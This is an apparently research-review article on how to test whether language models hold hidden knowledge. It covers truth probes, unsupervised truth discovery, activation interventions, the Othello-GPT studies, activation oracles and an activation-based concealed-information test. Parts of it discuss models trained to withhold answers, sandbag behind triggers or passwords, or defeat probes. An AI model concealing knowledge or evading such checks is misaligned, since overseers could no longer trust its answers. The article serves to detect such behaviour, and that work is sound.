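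According to the same study, the models' yes-or-no answers were poor mainly because the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. Much of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore available from the outputs. This does not fully explain the *Inside-Out* results, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. But the finding does suggest that a tester should try several ways of reading the outputs before concluding that a fact is visible only inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three output-based methods, and a better method of that kind might have narrowed the gap.

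Another way to check how much the probe contributes is to apply the method to a different model's activations. If those activations predict the first model's correctness as well as its own do, the probe may be measuring how hard the questions are. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which investigates whether models have privileged access to their own correctness, cites a finding that predictors trained on past answers did about as well as probes made for a particular model.

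Even if the facts come from the models, the probe learned from labelled examples which direction in the activations goes with correct answers, and the experiment doesn't show that the models use that direction. The experiment also supplied the answers, so the models didn't have to produce them. The results are therefore good evidence that the models could often *recognise* a fact, in the sense that their activations differed for right and wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they could have recalled it.

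*On the Tip of the Tongue* takes a step towards testing recall without a probe. It gives a model the first token of the correct answer and checks whether the model completes the answer. Because the model could be guessing from the hint, the paper compares this result with what happens when the hint is the first token of a wrong answer that is of the same type and was equally probable beforehand.

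### Looking for truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs statements that someone has already labelled true or false. Those labels record what people believe, which may differ from what the model has learned, and people can't provide them for questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

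Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions. It attaches "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another, and collects the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and does the same for the "No" copies, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is at the end. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each copy a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", with as small a loss as possible:

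loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second part, the probe could make the loss zero by always outputting 0.5. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which here gives an 85% probability of "Yes". The loss doesn't show which end of the scale means true, so Burns and colleagues scored the method both ways and reported the higher accuracy.

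They tested six models on ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not trained on most of these sets, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards "Yes" or "No", were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

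Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can have zero loss even if it detects only whether a question contains the letter *z*. It sets *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions that contain the letter, and the reverse for all the others. Each pair then adds up to one and the smaller probability is always zero, so the loss is zero. The same construction works for any property that divides the questions into two groups.

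The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to see what training would find. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and repeated each test from 50 random starting points.

- They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead identified the final word with 100% accuracy.
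- They added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, also at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer.
- They asked for the topic of a text and described Alice as always giving the wrong answer when the topic was a company, without stating her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the probes followed Alice on companies, although they did well on other topics.

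Another possible explanation for the results on Alice's opinion is that the probe detected only whether her word matched the word at the end of the prompt. Under either explanation, the probe had not found the truth about the reviews.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that the method usually agreed with a standard technique that finds the direction in which activations vary most and ignores logical consistency. The method's results may therefore come mostly from the contrast between the "Yes" and "No" copies rather than from checking logical consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the copies, and that the method then assumes the next most prominent one is truth.

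One reply is that future methods could use more properties of knowledge than consistency under negation. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. Representing the beliefs of many people and groups can help a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Another reply is that only a few features behave like truth, so a researcher could inspect them all. But if the model represents many people's beliefs, there may be far too many such features to inspect.

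A tester checking founding years does not face this problem, because the correct years are public. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but such probes may still fail on material unlike their training examples.

### How far truth probes generalise

A probe that works on founding years but fails on capital cities has probably learned something narrower than truth. Results on transfer between factual topics are mostly encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, though not to more specialised subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

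How well a probe transfers depends partly on the statements used to train it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities. Even perfect transfer between topics does not guarantee that a probe detects dishonesty. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish honest answers from lies about geography, and it worked perfectly on science and history. But the study used one small model and 12 facts per topic, and it did not test transfer between formats, so the probe may have detected a feature of the format that all the lies shared.

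*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found early truth probes failed on negated statements, which suggested that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth. Later researchers designed probes to handle negation, but *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) still found failures on negated medical statements and on text from a different source. Changes in formality did little harm to the probes' performance.

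The right baseline can change how we interpret a poor score. *How High Is 0.6?* examined published probes trained on statements such as "Ninety is larger than ten" and tested on statements with "smaller". A classifier that uses only the wording gets all of the test statements wrong, because the patterns that marked true statements in training now mark false ones. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, little better than wording alone. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%, which is about what guessing would give but far above the baseline of zero, so it had picked up more than wording, though not enough to be useful.

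A tester who suspects concealment most needs to know whether a probe trained on plain statements still works when a model gives an answer it has reason to treat as false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on cases in which the model had changed its answer to one preferred by a user who claimed expertise.

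They got a similar result when the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on those statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Reversing the probe's verdicts would give 0.72, so a score that far below 0.5 doesn't mean the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about its own below-chance results. The labels marked true statements as lies, so the probe had probably learned part of the ordinary difference between true and false in reverse.

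Researchers disagree about what failed transfer shows. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* takes it as evidence that models represent truth separately for different tasks. Ying and colleagues reply that a shared direction may exist even if training on one kind of example does not find it. They trained a single probe on all their kinds of example together, and it did well on every kind, including the changed answers. That is good evidence for a shared direction in this model. But the probe needed labelled examples of each kind of lie, so a tester has little assurance that it would detect a kind of concealment missing from the training examples.

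Further training can make the problem worse. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained-only versions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four kinds of ordinary truth detected the changed answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained version but 0.62 in the chat version. A tester therefore cannot assume that a probe validated before a model's final training will work as well afterwards.

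A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many true statements when its cut-off is set to let few false ones through. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe once and applied it unchanged to new statements in 15 models, with a median AUROC of 0.96. When the cut-off passed only 1% of false statements, the probe caught a median of 50% of the true ones. Allowing 5% raised this to 76%. If a tester used the probe on 1,000 candidate answers, 100 of them correct, the strict cut-off would select about 50 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and the looser one about 76 correct and 45 wrong. With either cut-off, the probe could show that a model's activations distinguish true from false across a large set of facts, but it would not be reliable enough to settle whether the model knows a single fact, such as that the WHO began in 1948.

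## Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

A probe might recover a year, such as 1948, from a model's activations even if the later layers don't use it. Training can leave unused information like this as a by-product. To test whether the later layers use the year, a tester changes the activations while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as expected.

### Standards for representation and belief

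*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the pattern meets the first condition. To test the second, a researcher removes the information, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse. To test the third, the researcher corrects the information and checks whether the output gets better.

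Suppose a model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the researcher is right, the model should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what it would take for a model to have something like beliefs. They propose four standards for an internal representation that distinguishes statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

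| Standard | What it requires | A check involving 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The mark is mostly right where we expect the model to be right. | A probe accepts "The WHO began in 1948" and other well-known dates. |
| Coherence | The mark is consistent under negation, rewording and combination. | The probe rejects "The WHO did not begin in 1948". |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the mark works across subjects. | The probe also works on capital cities and chemistry. |
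| Use | The model relies on the mark to produce its output. | Switching the mark from true to false changes answers that depend on the year. |

A model can meet each standard to some degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single one is enough. Their earlier work showed that accuracy alone is too weak, because adding negated statements cut probes' accuracy on common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as "this is true". They require uniformity partly for practical reasons. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, a tester could not use one probe to read its beliefs on a new subject.

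The concealing model shows why it is hard to test whether a network uses what it encodes. Suppose the model uses information in its activations about the right year to pick the wrong one for each of 100 organisations. If a tester removes that information, the model has to guess, and its score rises from 0 to about 50. A tester who looks only for worse answers would wrongly conclude that the model was not using the information. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly point out that more accurate beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive, though it behaves differently in the two cases.

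Harding's definition can handle this example if the tester defines the task as giving the wrong year. But the same activations would then represent the year for one task and perhaps not for another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this dependence on the task makes claims about representation less general. It also rejects Harding's third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. A tester can avoid much of this dispute by reporting which information they changed and how the answers changed as a result.

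### Removing, adding and swapping activations

The simplest way to remove information is to delete the direction that a linear probe reads. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the tester replaces each activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. For *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gives the same output for every input. If the model stops giving the right answers, its later layers probably depended on something along that direction.

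But almost any large change to the activations can make a model worse, so the tester needs to compare the deletion with random changes of the same size. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 values, deleting a random direction typically moves an activation by only about 1.6% of its length. If deleting the probe's direction moves it by 20%, the random changes should be scaled up to 20% too. If the probe's direction mattered no more than a random one, we would expect deleting it to do more damage than all of 99 such changes only one time in 100.

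The deletion may also remove something else. Harding gives the example of a model that correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If removing information about singular and plural makes the two forms equally likely, the model seems to have used that information, but the deletion might instead have damaged the model's encoding of the sentence's structure, so that it no longer connected the verb with "man". Probing for other properties before and after the deletion can reveal such damage.

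If deleting a direction does not change the network's answer, the network may still hold the information along other directions, or later layers may make up for the loss. One method therefore trains a new linear probe after each deletion and deletes that probe's direction too, until no linear probe succeeds. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can still recover the property after this.

Steering adds a direction to the activations, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. A change in the answer shows that later layers respond to the direction, though they may not normally rely on it. Adding a direction that represents 1948 could make even the untaught model write 1948, just as putting the year in the prompt would. To check for this, the tester can add the same direction while asking about other organisations. If the model answers 1948 for all of them, the answer came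 from the added direction. The tester again needs to compare the results with those from random directions of the same length.

Some directions that a probe can read do not steer the model's behaviour. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer it.

Both deletion and steering can create states that never occur in the model's normal operation. If a value along some direction normally lies between 5 and 9, setting it to zero may produce strange behaviour that reveals little about the model's usual computation. Replacing the value with its average is safer. For steering, the tester can keep the value within its normal range and check whether the effect grows gradually with *α*.

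In a swap test, the tester copies activations from one run of the model into another, so each inserted value is one the model really produced. Suppose a model correctly answers that the WHO began in 1948 and NATO in 1949. The tester saves an activation from the NATO question and inserts it at the same point while the model processes the WHO question. If the answer changes to 1949, the activation affects the answer, but it could carry either the year or the organisation's identity. The tester can then repeat the swap with questions about headquarters. If the answer changes from Geneva to Brussels, the activation probably carried the organisation's identity, and the model looked up the year later.

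Swapping activations works best with two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, and Harding points out that such pairs are hard to find outside simple cases. The resulting combination can also be unnatural even when each part is normal, because it mixes activations from the NATO question with activations from the WHO question.

### Board positions in a network trained on Othello moves

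The best-known test of whether a network uses what it encodes involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves determines the position, but working out a disc's colour may require following the whole game.

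In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. They did not give it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was still 0.02% on test games that included ones with that opening.

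They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, but non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. On a network with random weights, the non-linear probes got about 26% wrong, so the probes had not simply learned to work out the board from the moves.

To test whether the network used the board state it encoded, Li and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original position. If ten moves were legal on the edited board, for example, they compared those with the network's ten most probable moves and counted the moves that appeared in only one list.

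Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network's activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear probes did badly because they looked for black and white, and a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, so the information was there in a simple form. With the new probes, the researchers could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a direction to the activations in each layer.

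| Edit | Study | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that can occur in play | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that cannot occur in play | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

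Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The baseline in the table is no edit, which is a less demanding comparison than a random change of the same size. But a random change would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves for a particular new board. The network also responded with the correct legal moves to boards that cannot occur in play, which helps to answer the worry about unnatural states.

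*How High Is 0.6?* later compared the probes with a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The activations therefore record which squares players have used and also contain most of the information that comes from following the flips.

### How far the Othello result extends

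The network does not always depend on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Editing the encoded board still worked in late games, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network may use the board alongside other methods.

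OthelloGPT also seems to work out the board from many narrow rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule does not apply elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such neurons by describing each neuron's activity with a decision tree. A network can therefore use a representation of the board without having learned the rules in the general form people state them in.

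A stronger challenge comes from a second network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 games between tournament players. Non-linear probes of this network could read up to about 91% of squares correctly. But according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Vafa and colleagues found that the network does not treat identical boards as the same state. It may predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that leads to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal moves, most of the games it produced became invalid. The network trained on random games did treat identical boards as the same state.

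Cao and colleagues found that the network trained on random games mostly follows the rules, although the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Their probes could separate legal from illegal moves, but the researchers left testing whether changing the activations would cause illegal moves to later work.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) looked for the same result in seven language models and found that they learned similar features of the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games that differ in their starting boards, legal moves and rules for updating the board. Researchers can use these games to check whether a network's activations follow the board when the same moves lead to different positions.

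None of these results shows that language models in general understand the world. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the view that language models build world models, and concluded that they understand the world to some extent. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show a learned representation that helps predict moves. But it argues that calling this a world model does not justify attributing wider abilities to the network, such as being able to build a new model of something else.

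Othello is also unusually easy to test, because anyone who knows the rules can calculate exactly what should follow from flipping a disc. There is no complete list of what follows from changing a founding year, but a tester can check some of the consequences. If an edit changes the WHO's founding year from 1948 to 1949, the model should output 51 as the WHO's age in 2000, and it should no longer output that the WHO is older than NATO. If only the direct answer changes, the edit did not change the kind of common cause that Evans and Davies required for tacit knowledge.

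### Where a fact seems to be and where editing works

Developers would like interventions to also show where a model stores a fact, so that they could change or remove it there. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, used a method called causal tracing to choose where to edit. The tester first adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer produces the answer. The tester then restores the original activations in one place at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

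Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to 1948 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, but only 5% after someone adds noise to the words "World Health Organization". Restoring the original activations in one layer raises the probability to 60%, which recovers about 65% of the drop. This seems to suggest that the layer stores the fact and that an edit would work best there.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested this by comparing the tracing results for individual facts with the success of edits in different layers, and found almost no relationship. Some layers were better to edit than others, but a fact's tracing results added almost nothing to predicting where editing would succeed.

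Tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to recover the answer, but the information may only pass through some of them. Editing changes weights so that the model gives a new answer, which can work without removing the original one.

### Abilities that appear inside a model first

Interventions can also bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in small models that generate pictures. They trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Throughout training, they repeatedly tested whether each model could generate small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures.

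With ordinary prompts, some training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. When Park and colleagues strengthened the blue component of the model's internal representation of the prompt, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour value in the prompt also worked from about that point, so a tester without access to the activations could have found the ability, but only with an unusual prompt.

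The intervention cannot by itself explain the ability, because the same intervention failed before about 6,000 training steps. Something in the model must have changed at that point. Park and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to vary colour and size separately, and only later learns to connect ordinary prompts with that ability. As evidence, they put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions, which then succeeded from about the same point as with the other two methods.

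They also trained a model on pictures of faces that included no women wearing hats. The model never learned to produce women in hats from ordinary prompts in two million training steps, but interventions could make it do so from about step 500,000. They suggest that such hidden abilities are common in generative models, although most of their evidence comes from simple artificial pictures. Language models may behave differently, and a failed intervention is weak evidence that an ability is absent, as the failure of steering in *The Elicitation Game* showed.

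### Tools that turn activations into text

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so a tester has to suspect that a network encodes something before looking for it. Newer tools describe activations in words. One kind, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The developer inserts activation vectors at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt, adds a question in ordinary language after them, and trains the oracle on examples with known answers.

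In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on varied tasks. The oracles also worked on types of question they hadn't been trained on, and they matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of how well they found hidden properties in models.

A natural language autoencoder does not need examples with known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that it consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. The developers tested the method on three of Anthropic's Claude models and found the descriptions readable and informative.

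A description can contain false statements even when the reconstruction is close. The descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model was processing, and more training does not make these errors less frequent. Testers can catch them by checking the original text, but they cannot check a claim about a hidden belief this way.

Oracles also answer without indicating how sure they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning from the developers of one oracle that it often answers "even when confidence is low". Sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree removes some unstable answers, but an oracle can make the same mistake every time. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, because it can be present in the activations even when the oracle can't put it into words.

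When the test is for factual knowledge, an oracle may also supply the answer from its own weights, since it is a copy of a model that may know the fact. If it reads the activations from a question about the WHO and writes "1948", the year the WHO was founded, it may have found only the organisation's name in those activations. A tester could check by giving the oracle activations from a closely related model that was never taught the year. If it still writes "1948", the year is coming from the oracle.

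Even an accurate description of a network's activations shows only what they contain. To test whether the network uses that information, a tester could change "1948" to "1949" in a natural language autoencoder's description, rebuild the activation from both versions, and add the difference to the network's activations. This test would need the same controls as steering, including a random change of the same size.

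A tester can reasonably use oracles and autoencoders to find possible latent knowledge, but both can produce false statements, so the tester has to check each finding with questions, probes and interventions.

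## What to conclude when the tests disagree

When a model passes some of the five tests and fails others, counting the results rarely settles what it knows. It is more useful to ask what state of the model would produce that combination of results, what else could produce it, and which further test would distinguish the two explanations.

### Patterns of results

The table below lists eight combinations of results. It assumes the tester has a set of independent facts with the same history, because one fact gives too little evidence for most of the tests. A plus means results clearly above chance, and a minus means near chance. "Few examples" means a handful of solved questions in the prompt, and "retraining" means longer fine-tuning on some of the facts followed by a test on the others. For an intervention, a plus means altering the activations that seem to encode the answer changes the output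 as predicted, while random changes of the same size do not.

| Asking | Few examples | Retraining | Probe | Intervention | Likeliest explanation | Main rival | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + in some wordings | + | + | + | + | The model has the facts, but only some wordings reach them. | The successful wordings hint at the answers. | Put the same wordings to a never-taught baseline. |
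| Below chance | Varies | + | + | + | The model is concealing the answers. | It follows a shortcut, such as picking the later year. | Write questions on which the shortcut gives the right answer. |
| − | + | + | + | + | The model had the facts but did not answer in the expected way. | The examples contain a pattern. | Give a never-taught baseline the same examples. |
| − | − | + | + | + | Earlier training concealed the answers. | The retraining text hints at the answers left out of it. | Give a never-taught baseline the same retraining. |
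| − | − | + | − | − | The answers survive in the weights, but the model no longer computes them when asked. | It computes them in a form the probe cannot read. | Try another kind of probe, or copy the activations into the original model. |
| − | − | − | + | − | The activations carry related information that the model does not use. | The probe learned the answers from the wording. | Train the same probe on a never-taught baseline. |
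| + | + | + | + | − | The model has the facts, but its answers depend on other activations. | Later layers made up for the change. | Alter several layers at once. |
| − | − | − | − | − | The model lacks the facts. | It can produce them only as part of its training text. | Have it continue that text. |

Suppose a tester asks each of the four models from the opening example two-choice questions about the founding years of the WHO and 99 other organisations. Within each model, all 100 years have the same history.

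The untaught model gets about 50 questions right and stays near chance in every test. The wording-bound model also gets about 50 right, but it completes 90 of 100 unfinished sentences correctly. The concealing model gets only five right, which guessing would almost never produce, so the tester's next step is to rule out a shortcut.

The unlearned model starts at about 50, which is chance. If it answers most of the last 20 questions correctly after retraining on the other 80, the unlearning concealed the years. If it stays at chance, the unlearning may have erased them. Its results then match the untaught model's, so the five tests alone cannot show that it once had the years. A developer with a copy from before the unlearning can show that it did.

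Some disagreements are more informative than others. Suppose each fact in a set is equally likely to be present or absent. A probe detects 60% of the facts that are present, retraining detects 90%, and each falsely detects 5% of those that are absent. If the probe fails and retraining succeeds, the chance that the fact is present is 88% (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.0475)). If the probe succeeds and retraining fails, the chance is 56%. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent.

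*On the Tip of the Tongue* gave models the first token of the right answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of at least two tokens. But the first token of a wrong answer changed the models' answers about as often, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that a model knew the right one. The models' confidence is better evidence. On 60–67% of questions, they were more confident in what followed the right token than in what followed the wrong one, compared with 50% expected by chance. That suggests some recognition across many questions, but it can't establish whether a model recognized the answer to any particular question.

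*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that linear probes could still identify a class that classifiers had unlearned. But probes also did well on a classifier that had never seen the class, because features learned from other classes were enough to pick it out. The probes' success alone therefore doesn't show that the first classifiers still knew the class.

### A recognition test for withheld answers

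Investigators can use the Concealed Information Test to find out whether a suspect recognises a detail of a crime. They present the true detail among plausible alternatives and check whether the suspect's body responds more strongly to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted the test by measuring activations instead of bodily responses.

The tester gives the model multiple-choice questions and records the activation vector at the last token of each option. The first questions are ones that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each of these, the tester subtracts the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the right one, then averages the differences over all the questions to get a direction, *w*. On a new question, each option's score is the dot product of its vector with *w*, and the highest-scoring option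 counts as the one the model recognises.

Suppose a test scores the options for the WHO's founding year as 0.2 for 1946, 1.9 for 1948, 0.5 for 1949 and −0.1 for 1951, and the model answers 1949. The test picks 1948 because it has the highest score. That score is 1.4 higher than the score for the model's own answer, and a large difference suggests concealment.

Dingeto compared how often the test picked the right option with how often it did so on questions whose answers the model did not know. With four options, chance is 0.25.

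| Model | Right option picked | Baseline for unknown items |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary models, told in the prompt to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model unless a trigger is present | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked model built by other researchers | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Model built by other researchers with a lock that acts on its activations | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
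| Gemma-2-9B before unlearning with RMU | 0.85 | |
| The same model after unlearning with RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The test therefore worked about as well on the models trained to withhold answers as on a model without that training, except on the one that imitated a weaker model. After RMU, the test did hardly better than on questions the model had never been able to answer. The 95% interval for the 0.39 runs from 0.30 to 0.49, so a small amount of the knowledge may remain.

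A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Suppose a model picks the right option 85% of the time when it knows the answer and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it was 50% likely to know the answer before the test, one correct pick raises that to only 74%. Nine correct picks on ten independent facts are much stronger evidence, since a model that knew none of the facts would get at least nine right only about once in 7,000 tests.

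Dingeto also checked whether the model responds to the direction. Adding *w* to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of matched size. Adding the direction that favours the option's letter at the same place had no effect, so *w* does more than push the model towards saying a particular letter. The check also succeeded on Phi-4, which chose the wrong option 12.2% of the time. It is less clear whether the model normally relies on the direction, because Dingeto's test of removing it did not show that it was necessary.

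The test needs a list of candidate answers. For questions without options, Dingeto made the list from answers sampled from the model, but the test then did just slightly better than a classifier that used only the text (0.74 against 0.68). Detecting concealment without knowing the right answers also requires a copy of the model from before the training under suspicion. The test can't distinguish an erased fact from one the model never had, and a model trained against the probe can defeat it. The cleanest evidence that erasure was limited to the intended subject comes from a single RMU run, and even there recognition in two neighbouring subjects fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and from 0.76 to 0.51.

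### Gone by one criterion and present by another

Judging by Dingeto's probe, RMU removed the unlearned knowledge. This seems to conflict with Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts from pretraining, even after RMU, which implies that most of the knowledge was still there.

Both verdicts can be correct because they are based on different standards for removal. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same, and accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. Deeb and Roger count it as removed only if the weights contain no information about the answers. Knowledge that returns only after retraining is therefore gone by Dingeto's standard but not by Deeb and Roger's, so a claim that a fact is "gone" is incomplete without the standard used.

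The two results also come from different models and questions, which could explain part of the disagreement. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) avoided this problem by applying both kinds of test to the same small models. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of 108 invented people, then applied unlearning to 48 of them. For comparison, Kaleem trained never-taught baselines and "suppressed" models, in which unlearning could change only the upper layers, so the lower layers still encoded the cities whatever the model answered.

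Asking questions barely separated the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Last-layer probes separated them with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, and gains from retraining with 0.65 to 0.80. Both tests therefore detected knowledge that Kaleem knew was present. But their results differed for Qwen3 after ordinary unlearning with RMU. The last-layer probe scored 0.50, which is chance, while retraining scored 0.82.

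Kaleem reports the same split for NPO, a variant of gradient ascent that limits how hard training pushes against each answer, but the evidence there is weaker. On Qwen3, the AUROC was 0.57–0.62 for the last-layer probe and 0.58–0.61 for retraining, so the two tests gave similar results on that measure. They differ clearly only when Kaleem places the average scores on a scale from the never-taught model to a model that has the facts.

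A plausible explanation for the RMU result is that the probe measures what the model computes now, while retraining changes what it computes. RMU disturbs the model's activations on a subject, so the right city may never appear there in a form the probe can detect. Most of the weights that used to produce it may still be intact, in which case retraining only has to undo the disturbance.

The kind of probe matters too. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained probes that write out an answer instead of choosing among options. The probes recovered substantial information from models unlearned with RMU, a method that had done well against linear probes. In another example, a model unlearned with NPO was asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a party. It answered 2004, but a probe on one of its late layers produced the correct year, 2005. These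 probes start as copies of the model's final scoring step, which has about 131 million adjustable numbers in a model like Llama 2 7B. They therefore need a never-taught baseline even more than linear probes do.

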